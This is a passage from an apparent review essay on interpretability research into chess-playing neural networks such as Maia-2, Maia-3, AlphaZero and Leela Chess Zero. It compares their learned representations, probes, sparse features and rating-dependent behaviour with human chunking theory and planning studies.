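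Maia-3 only loosely resembles a skilled player as chunking theory describes one. It calculates a score for every legal move and then has to lower the scores of the poor ones. In chunking theory, a familiar pattern brings a few good moves to mind, and the player never thinks of the pointless ones. These two processes are hard to distinguish in De Groot's records of players thinking aloud, because players won't mention a move if they suppress it quickly or never think of it.

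De Groot's observation also concerned a difference between players of different strengths, but the study of this head used only one rating. To support the comparison, the head would have to count more heavily against pointless moves at a rating of 2700 than at 1200. Later studies also found that stronger players do search more, which complicates the human side of the comparison.

### Board states and player skill in models trained on game text

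Before Maia-3, most work of this kind used language models trained on the text of human games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) used two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, trained on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned to predict the next character in each game's text, without being given a board or the rules.

Karvonen trained a probe for each square to identify the piece on it, if any. The probes were right 99.6% of the time on the larger network and 74.7% of the time on a network with random weights. Much of the board is therefore easy to guess, but the trained network had clearly learned to represent the rest. Karvonen had the probes label pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black, because earlier researchers had found that a network trained on the game Othello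 represented its board that way. Maia-3's designers built the same arrangement into its input, which always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

The text models also learned about the players. A probe could classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model had never received a rating, so it must have inferred something about skill from the moves. Unlike a chunk, which describes only the position, a feature in such a network could be active because of who seems to be playing.

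Karvonen tested whether the network uses its record of the board by editing that record. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network relied on the record, it should then play as though the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece from about 41% to as much as 92%. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were moves of the missing piece.

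These experiments show that the network tracks individual pieces and uses that information, which meets the information criterion and part of the use criterion. They don't test grouping, because Karvonen read and edited one square at a time.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, looked for sparse features in the smaller of these networks using sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for this. Some features were tied to squares, such as one for a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move. Others responded to relations between pieces. One responded to a rook threatening a queen, and another to moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, both regardless of where the pieces stood.

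Their main aim was to measure how good a set of features is. They wrote programs to label board properties, including the 768 combinations of a piece and a square (12 × 64). For a set of properties $G$, they defined coverage as

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i, g),$$

where $F_1$ is a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if feature $f_i$ is active on nearly all the positions with property $g$ and on few others. A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has its own perfect feature. Their second measure tried to rebuild the whole board from features that were at least 95% reliable signs of some piece on some square.

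When explaining the second measure, Karvonen and colleagues mention features for "common configurations of pieces", each of which would reliably indicate several pieces at once. Such a feature sounds like a chunk, but they didn't count or test such features, and there are two reasons for caution.

First, many pieces are nearly always on their expected squares. In the opening, White's king is usually on e1 or g1, and a white pawn is usually on h2. A feature that responds only to a knight on f3 could therefore also reliably predict the pawn on h2.

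The other reason is that the method itself favours groups. Suppose a network stores the five pieces of a castled king separately, along five perpendicular directions of strength 1. The training penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder equals the total activation of its features, so five single-piece features add 5. If the pieces almost always appear together, one combined feature can rebuild the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. The autoencoder will then tend to learn a "castled king" feature that reflects how often the pieces appear together, even though the network has no such unit. That feature would seem to meet the first and third requirements for a chunk, and only a test on the network's own activations or output would reveal the mistake.

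### Editing the board through sparse features

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared sparse features with ordinary probes as tools for editing a network's internal representation of the board. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games, and 99.9% of the moves it recommended were legal. Like Karvonen, they removed the piece the network would have moved from this representation, then measured how much of the network's probability fell on moves that were legal without that piece.

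With no edit, the figure was 41%. Edits based on ordinary probes raised it to nearly 89%, across almost half a million trials. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Edits based on sparse features barely improved on no edit at all. Sparse features were also less accurate for reading the board, reaching 88% at best, compared with 95% for ordinary probes.

Davis and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to how sparse autoencoders learn. The training includes no information about what a piece or a square is, so the autoencoders divide the activations in whatever way reconstructs them with few active features. The results also fit this explanation because, on average, only about 14 features were active at a time, fewer than the number of pieces on most boards. The features had to cover several pieces each or leave some out, and the loss of accuracy suggests that they left many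 out.

This result counts seriously against sparse features as a description of the board, but it is weak evidence against chunks. The test was to delete one piece, and the ordinary probes had been trained specifically to identify individual pieces. If a network had a single feature for a castled king, turning it down to remove the pawn on g2 would also affect the king, the rook and the other pawns. A fairer test for chunks would remove a whole familiar group and compare the result with removing the same number of unrelated pieces.

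Their results also show that the layers where probes read the board best can differ from those where edits work best. The probes were most accurate at the seventh and eighth layers, but edits worked best between the third and seventh. By the later layers, the network had apparently already used the information, so changing it had less effect. A researcher who looked for chunks only where a probe reads them most accurately might wrongly conclude that they don't influence the move.

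Davis and colleagues trained separate probes for a piece's type and its colour, and found that the direction for, say, a black knight was close to the sum of the directions for "black" and "knight". This is evidence that the network builds its representations from parts, but only for single pieces. It doesn't show how the network represents five pieces around a king.

### How the evidence measures up

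| Requirement | Closest evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to several pieces together | Features for pins and for attacked and defended knights, from Monroe and colleagues | Probably met by some features |
| Responds more to the group than to the sum of its parts | Interaction for knight forks, from Litman | Little sign of it before the final scores; untested for typical chunks |
| Tracks how common the group is | None | Untested |
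| Prompts a move | Steering in Maia-2, from Jiao and colleagues | Met by some features, but nobody has shown that these represent groups |

No single feature has passed more than one of these tests, and no published study seems to apply all four to the same feature. The attacked and defended knight would be a good feature to test first. In Position A, a researcher could move White's bishop off the diagonal from a2, then Black's bishop off c6, then both, and calculate $I$ for the knight's square. If the feature matters for the capture on d5, strengthening it should then make that capture more or less likely.

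Templates have had even less attention, and nobody appears to have looked for their slots in a chess network. The test is also harder to design. Maia-3 already records where every piece stands, so finding the white queen's square in its activations wouldn't be evidence of a template. The test would have to show that the network attaches that detail to a familiar type of position. Researchers could train a probe to read the queen's square from the activations for d4. If the probe succeeded when d4 held an isolated pawn but failed in similar positions where the pawn had friendly pawns on adjacent files, the pawn structure would be acting somewhat like a template's core, with the queen's square in a slot.

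The main obstacle to the simpler tests may be practical. As of July 2026, Litman had asked for the Maia-3 transcoder to look for a dedicated fork feature, but had not been able to get it. Two months later, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* still listed as an open question whether a fork is more than the sum of its parts.

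## How skill changes representations in players and in networks

Chunking theory attributes weak play largely to missing knowledge. A club player has fewer and smaller chunks than a master, so fewer positions bring a good move to mind. But players can also choose a bad move when they have the knowledge they need. In Position A, one player might not realise that the knight on d5 is the only defender of the bishop on e7. Another might realise it and still refuse to give up the bishop on a2. Both would reject the best move, and nobody could tell from their moves which one lacked the knowledge.

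The same question arises when an imitation network plays like a weak player. Suppose Maia-2 leaves a piece undefended when its rating input is 1000 but protects it when the input is 2000. At 1000, the threat may be missing from the network's activations, or it may be present but have too little influence on the move. Jiao and colleagues call the first a difference in knowledge encoding and the second a difference in knowledge externalization.

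Training encourages Maia-2 to keep the knowledge because the same weights have to predict players at every rating, and strong players do respond to the threat. Detecting it also helps to predict weak players, because some of them will notice it. Detecting things that weak players usually overlook would improve predictions less in a separate network trained only on their games.

### Are concepts harder to read at low ratings?

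*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* examined networks trained to imitate players at different skill levels. Human chess concepts could be read from the networks' activations, and many were easier to read in networks that imitated stronger players. Chunking theory would predict this if the networks resembled people. The study also found that simple concepts were easiest to read in early layers and that complex ones emerged later. This order is weaker evidence that the networks resemble people, since any network that builds complex concepts out of simple ones would show it.

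Jiao and colleagues found almost no effect of skill in Maia-2. Of their 172 concepts, 128 concern a threat to the piece on a given square, meaning the piece has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, the safety of the king and queen, and structural facts such as having two bishops. For each concept and each of Maia-2's 11 rating categories, they trained a probe on the same set of positions. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

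The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first of Maia-2's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. Across the 11 ratings, the standard deviation of a concept's accuracy averaged only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating averaged about 95.5% accuracy at the others. Accuracy fell most, to about 93%, when Jiao and colleagues trained probes at the highest rating and tested them at the lowest. The error rate therefore rose from about 4% to 7%, so the rating does change the activations slightly.

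Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. The rating affects only the two transformer blocks, which come after the network has processed the board and add to the existing activations. A simple fact encoded before the blocks will therefore stay readable unless they cancel it. Jiao and colleagues probed only after the blocks, so their results don't show how much of the 96% was there before the rating had any effect.

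Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for four concepts before and after these blocks. Before the blocks, the results can't vary with the rating. After them, two concepts became easier to read as the rating rose: Stockfish's overall evaluation of a middlegame position and its assessment of how well White's pieces stand. The other two, whether the player has both bishops and whether the player can capture the queen, stayed level. Those two are also on Jiao and colleagues' list, so the studies agree on the concepts they share.

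The skill-dependent concepts were also harder to read after the blocks than before them. Tang and colleagues suggest that the blocks may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 evaluates the position better at an early stage than its output reflects, and less of that evaluation reaches the output when it imitates a weak player. For these concepts, some information is lost at low ratings even though the network's weights stay the same.

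This helps to explain the apparent conflict with *Identifying Concepts*. Readability can rise with skill inside a single network, so the difference doesn't have to come from comparing several. The choice of concepts matters too. Jiao and colleagues deliberately left out concepts that depend on future moves, but an engine's evaluation depends heavily on those moves. Their list would miss the main point of Position A, where White threatens none of Black's pieces by their definition. The knight on d5 has two attackers but three defenders, and the knight on f6 shields the bishop on e7 from attack. A player sees the combination only by considering what happens after the first capture.

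Comparing separate networks could still account for part of the conflict. The abstract of *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* refers to "neural networks trained to emulate human play across differing skill levels", which suggests a set like the nine original Maias. Such networks differ in their training games as well as in the skill they imitate, and they can also differ by chance. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in only 1% for the nine separate networks.

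A direct test would compare the original Maias with Maia-2 at matching ratings, using the same concepts and positions. If simple threats were harder to read in the weakest Maia but equally easy at every Maia-2 setting, the likely cause would be training on weak players' games alone. If only evaluations changed with skill in both the original Maias and Maia-2, the type of concept would matter more than the number of networks. Training each Maia several times from different random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

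### Recovering better moves at low ratings

Even when a probe detects a threat in the activations, they may not contain enough information to choose the right response. Jiao and colleagues therefore tried to get better moves out of Maia-2's low-rating activations. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, finds the best move at the highest, and changes from wrong to right only once in between. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Tang and colleagues had found a single change from wrong to right in about 22% of positions, including those where the wrong move was not a blunder, so the experiment covers a minority of positions, chosen because the rating makes a clear difference.

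In their main experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer. At rating $e$, the earlier parts of Maia-2 turn a position into a list of 1,024 numbers, $z_e$. The output layer turns these into move scores with a weighted sum:

$$s = W z_e + b.$$

The retraining changed $W$ and $b$, which make up 8.2% of the network's parameters, and left unchanged everything that produces $z_e$. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. A position was suitable if the best move dealt with the concept, for instance by defending a threatened piece, and the lowest-rating move didn't. They trained each layer to choose the best move at every rating, then tested it on new positions of the same kind.

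In a separate experiment, they kept the original output layer and used sparse features. In the second transformer block, they amplified the features most closely associated with each concept. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features. The table shows how often Maia-2's first choice was the best move.

| Rating | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
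|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The starting figure is low partly because of how the positions were chosen. The band below 1200 covers two of Maia-2's rating categories. The positions were selected so that Maia-2 gets every one wrong in the lower category, so all its correct answers come from the category between 1100 and 1199. Retraining still produced a large improvement, cutting the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% at ratings where the unmodified network had failed.

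An invented example with two numbers instead of 1,024 shows what this result implies. Suppose $t$ indicates that a piece is undefended and equals 1 at every rating, while $k$ varies with rating and equals 2 for a weak player and 0 for a strong one. The original output layer scores capturing the piece above other moves if $t - k$ is positive.

| | Weak player | Strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, $t - k$ | −1 | +1 |
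| Retrained score, $t$ | +1 | +1 |

The retrained layer finds the capture at both ratings because $t$ already contained the information. The rating had its effect through $k$, which the retrained layer gives no weight, so the layer's success doesn't show where $k$ came from.

Maia-2's original output layer is identical at every rating and doesn't receive the rating as an input. If the network prefers different moves at different ratings, the activations reaching that layer must already differ. The normal adaptation therefore begins in the earlier transformer blocks, and the retrained output layer compensates for it. Jiao and colleagues also make this distinction, and describe the output layer as a convenient place to intervene.

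They also checked whether the new layers had merely learned to correct low-rating activations. When they trained the layers only on activations from the highest rating, accuracy below 1200 still reached 80.0%. The invented network could do this too if the weight on $t$ rose from 1 to 3, which would make the score for a weak player $3 - 2 = +1$.

However, a shortcut could explain part of the improvement. For example, one concept is that an enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Every position used for this concept contains such a piece, and the best move always deals with it, usually by capturing it. An output layer could do well by favouring every legal capture on e5, without using the activations to judge whether the capture is good. Of the 172 concepts, 144 name a particular square, so a similar shortcut could work for many of them.

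Jiao and colleagues tested each layer on positions chosen for other concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, it did worse on average than the unmodified network. They took this as evidence that the recovered knowledge is specific to a concept, but a layer that captured on e5 too readily would produce the same pattern. A better control would use positions in which the piece on e5 has too few defenders but capturing it is a mistake. A layer that had recovered real chess judgement should not capture the piece.

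Amplifying features avoids retraining, and random features had little effect. The shortcut is still a concern, because a stronger signal for a threatened piece on e5 might lead Maia-2 to capture there when capturing is bad. But the result shows that amplifying information Maia-2 already represents can change its moves. After amplification, the original probes' average accuracy differed by only 0.86 percentage points, so they could read the concepts about as well as before.

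The experiments make it unlikely that Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings because it fails to detect simple threats. They leave open whether it loses more complex knowledge, which the 172 concepts don't cover. They also can't show whether weak human players have the same unused knowledge, because training doesn't require the network to make mistakes for the same reasons people do. For example, if 70% of weak players overlook a threat, Maia-2 can predict this accurately by always detecting the threat and giving the right response a probability of 30%.

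### Deeper attention at higher ratings

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* ablated attention heads in Maia-3 to find which parts of the network normally respond to the rating, which retraining an output layer can't reveal. The study used the middle-sized version, which has eight layers of 16 heads each. It removed each head on its own and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, at each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500.

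To summarise the results, it calculated a centre of mass. Number the layers from 0 to 7, and let $m_\ell$ be the sum of the changes from ablating each head in layer $\ell$, ignoring whether a change was up or down. The centre of mass is

$$C = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that only two heads affect a move. At a low rating, removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 0.3. Then

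$$C = \frac{2 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.3}{0.6 + 0.3} = 3.$$

At a high rating, the shallow head still has an effect of 0.6, but the deep head's effect has grown to 1.2. This increase alone moves the centre one layer deeper, to layer 4.

The study began with moves that fork the king and queen, using only positions in which Maia-3 preferred the fork at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre of mass moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.52 for both rook and pawn forks. For each piece, it moved deeper at all 18 steps between ratings. A second method similarly showed that a fork's score reached 75% of its final value in a later layer at higher ratings.

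Most of this shift happens among weak players. For knight forks, the total shift is 0.88 layers, of which 0.50 come between ratings of 700 and 1100 and only 0.14 between 1800 and 2500. Psychologists who compare masters with Class A players are studying a range closer to 1800–2500, although the rating scales differ. The shift seems to have more to do with getting past the beginner's stage than with becoming a master.

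Individual heads behave much like those in the invented example. One head in the third layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. The effects of two others, one in the sixth layer and one in the eighth, grew to between four and eight times their original size, and at a rating of 2500 these two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. The sixth-layer head follows the geometry of knight moves, as does the head in the smallest Maia-3 that, according to *Fork around and find out part 3*, discourages pointless knight moves.

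Maia-3's greater confidence in strong moves at high ratings does not fully explain why deeper heads matter more. The study also tracked Maia-3's most probable move other than the fork and its most probable blunder. Both became less probable as the rating rose, yet their centres of mass also moved deeper, by about 0.2 to 0.3 layers. Part of the 0.88 is therefore common to all kinds of moves. In the full set of knight-fork positions, the fork's centre of mass moved 0.51 layers further than that of the most probable other move.

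The paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite result, credited to Tom Griffiths of Princeton University. A skilled network might benefit from detecting forks early, because more later layers could then use the information. But this argument is about what a network learns during training. Maia-3's weights are fixed here, so changing the rating can only affect how the network uses the heads it already has.

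The growing influence of deeper heads looks like Jiao and colleagues' second explanation, in which the rating changes how the network uses its knowledge. But their evidence from Maia-2 may not apply to Maia-3, where the rating is part of the input for every square and can affect all eight layers, including those that first detect threats. A deep head that has little effect at a rating of 700 might be receiving less information, or later layers might make little use of its output. Probing Maia-3 at each rating, before and after these heads, could distinguish these possibilities.

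### Taking a fork apart

The study also tested which part of a fork causes the shift, using two altered versions of the same position. One removed the enemy queen, leaving a move that only gives check. The other moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square, leaving a move that only attacks the queen. The study then measured how far each move's centre of mass shifted between 700 and 2500.

The last column of the table shows the move Maia-3 liked best apart from the fork, in the original positions.

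| Forking piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Fork minus both parts | Best other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | −0.11 | 0.26 |

For the knight, the fork's shift is larger than the shifts of its two parts combined. According to the study, this is consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts. For the rook, the fork's shift is smaller than the shifts of its two parts combined.

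Neither comparison is a true interaction test. As with the castled king, such a test also needs a version with neither part, which here would be the same move without a check or an attack on the queen. Every move shifts deeper to some extent, and only this fourth version, which the study doesn't include, can measure that general shift. Adding back the shift of the best other move is a rough substitute. It raises the result to about 0.41 for the knight, 0.30 for the bishop and 0.15 for the rook, which turns the rook's result from negative to positive. These figures show only how much the missing measurement matters, because the best other move may itself give check or attack something, and often involves a different piece.

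Adding these shifts together is also a problem because a centre of mass is an average, and averages don't combine like sums. Suppose a network processed a fork by adding its responses to the check and to the queen attack. If the two responses were equally strong and their centres moved from 3.0 to 3.4 and from 3.0 to 3.3, the fork's centre would move from 3.0 to 3.35, a shift of 0.35 rather than 0.7. The shift could be larger if one part became more influential as the rating rose, again without any special unit for forks.

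Researchers therefore need to calculate the interaction from move scores, or from the effect of each head, before averaging. Litman did this with move scores and all four versions of the position, but only in the smallest Maia-3 at a rating of 2700. Running that test at ratings from 700 to 2500 would show whether Maia-3 treats a fork more like a single unit when it imitates stronger players. Such a change would resemble the growth of chunks in people more closely than would a change in the layer where the computation happens.

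The number of targets also seems to matter for knights. A knight move that attacked two pieces other than the king and queen shifted by 0.56 layers, more than a check alone. For bishops and rooks, the double attack shifted slightly less than the check. What the deeper heads compute seems to depend on the piece as well as the tactic.

### Planning depth in people

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* notes that people also go deeper as they improve, in that they plan further ahead. It cites *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which studied a simpler game than chess. Players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board and try to get four in a row.

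Planning can't be observed directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it from people's moves with a computer model. The model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and giving each a weight. It then tries possible moves, scores the resulting positions, and extends the line with the best play for both players. It drops unpromising lines and sometimes misses a feature, as a person might. For each player, they found the settings that best predicted the moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line the model had found when it stopped, counting both players' moves.

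The model also predicted behavior it hadn't been fitted to. Its searches took longer where people took longer, and they covered many of the squares that people looked at. When players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated planning depth rose with the time available, as expected if the estimate measures how much they calculate. Their results didn't improve, though, which the model explains by players overlooking more features when they had more time.

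Thirty people played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. According to the model, 36 points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer features. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. The quality of the weights, measured by how well the model's quick scores matched the true value of a position, fell slightly and lowered their ratings by about 7 points.

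This is the nearest human parallel to Jiao and colleagues' distinction. The players in the laboratory improved by taking account of features more consistently and calculating further, but they didn't get better at judging how much each feature was worth. In a sample of 1,000 people who played the game on a mobile app, that judgement improved too. These players had started with worse judgement, so they had more to learn. A hundred games of four-in-a-row are a poor guide to how ten years of chess changes memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts at chess, which has many less obvious features, also gain knowledge that novices lack.

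The estimates of planning depth, typically four to six moves, also need some caution because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, which people tend not to do. A version that stopped earlier gave lower estimates, but they still increased with practice.

Every measure of planning depth counts future moves, while a network's depth counts the processing steps it applies to the current position. The human estimates also come from a far more extensive search than a pass through eight layers. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a closely related model of an expert player, which extends its tree of possible moves 636 times to reach a depth of about five. A layer of Maia-3 could in principle work out something about a future move, but one layer need not correspond to one move.

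Chess puzzles can test whether deeper attention reflects longer plans. If it did, the solutions to longer puzzles should shift more as the rating rises. The study of Maia-3 compared the first move of each solution with the best other move in the same position. The excess shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was also 0.10 for long puzzles without a checkmate. Sacrifices, which usually make sense only to a player who looks beyond the immediate loss, showed no measurable excess. The largest shift among the puzzle types was 0.30, for smothered mate, another knight tactic. The depth of Maia-3's attention therefore doesn't measure planning, though these results don't rule out planning inside the model.

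Planning and pattern recognition are harder to separate in people. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the four-in-a-row study, describes a long debate over which accounts for most expertise. Van Opheusden and colleagues also gave players a memory test like De Groot's, and the stronger players were better at rebuilding the features the model uses to score positions. They suggest that sharper representations of these features let experts judge each position faster, which leaves time to consider more positions and look further ahead. Maia-3 can't improve this way because it doesn't search at any rating.

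## What networks learn without imitating human moves

Maia-3 has an attention head that evaluates knight moves, and probes can read threats from Maia-2's activations. Both networks learned from human games, but threats to pieces matter to any player trying to win, so these features may owe little to imitation. Networks that learned without human moves provide a control, because any human concept that appears in them can be learned without imitating people. Imitation could still affect how a network groups pieces or how much a concept influences its moves.

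AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess. It played against itself, and before each move a search tried out continuations, guided by the network's own move probabilities and evaluations. The network then learned to predict how much of the search went to each move. If $\pi(m)$ is that share and $p(m)$ is the network's probability, the part of the loss that concerns moves is

$$L = -\sum_m \pi(m) \ln p(m).$$

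Maia-3 minimises the same kind of loss, but with the move a person played in place of the search's preferences.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many of their concepts came from hand-written formulas in the chess engine Stockfish 8 for such things as king safety, mobility and threats. For these, they usually took White's score minus Black's. They added 116 more specific concepts, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They then calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 games in an archive of human play, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

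For each concept, they fitted a probe to the 16,384 activations $z$ at a given layer. If $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (w \cdot z_n + b - c_n)^2 + \lambda \left(\lVert w \rVert_1 + |b|\right).$$

The last term penalises large weights and makes the probe rely on only a few activations. McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on new positions with $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. They repeated this for all 20 layers and at many stages of a million-step training run. As controls, they trained probes on the network's input and on random numbers.

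Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input. The most striking example was Stockfish's overall evaluation, which combines all its formulas. The probes could hardly predict it early in training, but from 64,000 steps onward they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. AlphaZero's network therefore represents some consequences of the opponent's next move, even without its search. A second training run gave very similar results.

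AlphaZero also appears to have learned chess concepts in a familiar order. Its evaluations began to reflect the number and type of pieces between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter at about 32,000 steps, and standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in beginners' books. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions from different stages before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps evaluated material well and later versions improved most in king safety.

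Human beginners, like AlphaZero, learn the value of the pieces early. But losing a queen affects the result of a game more reliably than having a slightly exposed king does, so any learner may pick up piece values before king safety. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero represents positions as people do.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. In the surviving games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players later adopted a wider range of first moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Chance also affected which moves it came to prefer. In one common opening, the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred a pawn move. Chess theorists consider the two moves about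 equally good.

### Concepts that probes read poorly

The concepts with the lowest scores disproportionately involved pawns. A penalty on the probes' weights limited them to a few activations, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that this made information about pawns harder to read, since it is spread widely when there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure, or that it differs in this respect from the players Chase and Simon studied, whose most common chunks included pawn chains.

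Some concepts, including threats and the balance of material, were readable in early layers but much less so in later ones. AlphaZero may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns without naming concepts in advance. They split each layer's activations into 36 factors, which gave 720 in total. In the first layer, one factor marked squares that a piece could reach by a short diagonal move. In the third layer, another represented how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most factors in later layers remained unexplained.

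They also measured which pieces tended to be present when a single activation was high. One activation in the first layer responded to three pieces side by side on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them, which resembles a chunk. But rooks on a1 and a8 also appeared, because this arrangement is most common in the opening, when those rooks usually haven't moved. The method measures what occurs together in games, so it can't show whether the activation responds more to the three pieces together than to the sum of their separate effects.

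*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) probed the network that a later version of Stockfish uses to evaluate positions during its search. The network doesn't predict moves. The 100,000 positions used for probing came from data generated by Leela Chess Zero, not from human games. All of Stockfish's older, hand-written concepts were easier to read after the network's first hidden layer than from its input.

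Even so, a weighted sum of those concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety was a particularly poor match. In positions where the two evaluations differed, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the hand-written formula often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack on the king, while the network's evaluations were more realistic. A low probe score can therefore mean that the programmers' formula is a crude version of the concept, and a grandmaster's idea of king safety might match that formula poorly too.

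### Concepts that human games lack

Probes for named concepts can find only what people already know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people might not have. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves.

In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ that used as few activations as possible and always scored the chosen line at least as high:

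$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. A direction found this way may fit only one position, so they tested whether it could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the direction only if the earlier version learned more from these positions than from random ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

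To select for novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Because both sets of activations came from AlphaZero, the test can show that a concept is expressed better in AlphaZero's games, but not that humans don't know it. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

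In one test, four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, tried to find AlphaZero's move in chess puzzles. Each grandmaster's puzzles were based on three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
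| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's analysis and 24 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5 to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles that illustrated the same concept before seeing the analysis, and two of four new ones afterwards.

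The improvement is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues did not control for general learning, as they had when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. No group of grandmasters studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up material for active pieces, rather than particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

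AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant. Players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that influence which ideas they consider. AlphaZero seems to follow these rules less closely, so it could share much of a grandmaster's information about a position and still use it differently.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

A player considering the capture on d5 in Position A can imagine the resulting position. Without search, Leela Chess Zero's network has to choose a move in a single pass through its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether the network still represents future moves. It has 15 layers, learned from self-play, and reaches a Lichess rating above 2600 without search.

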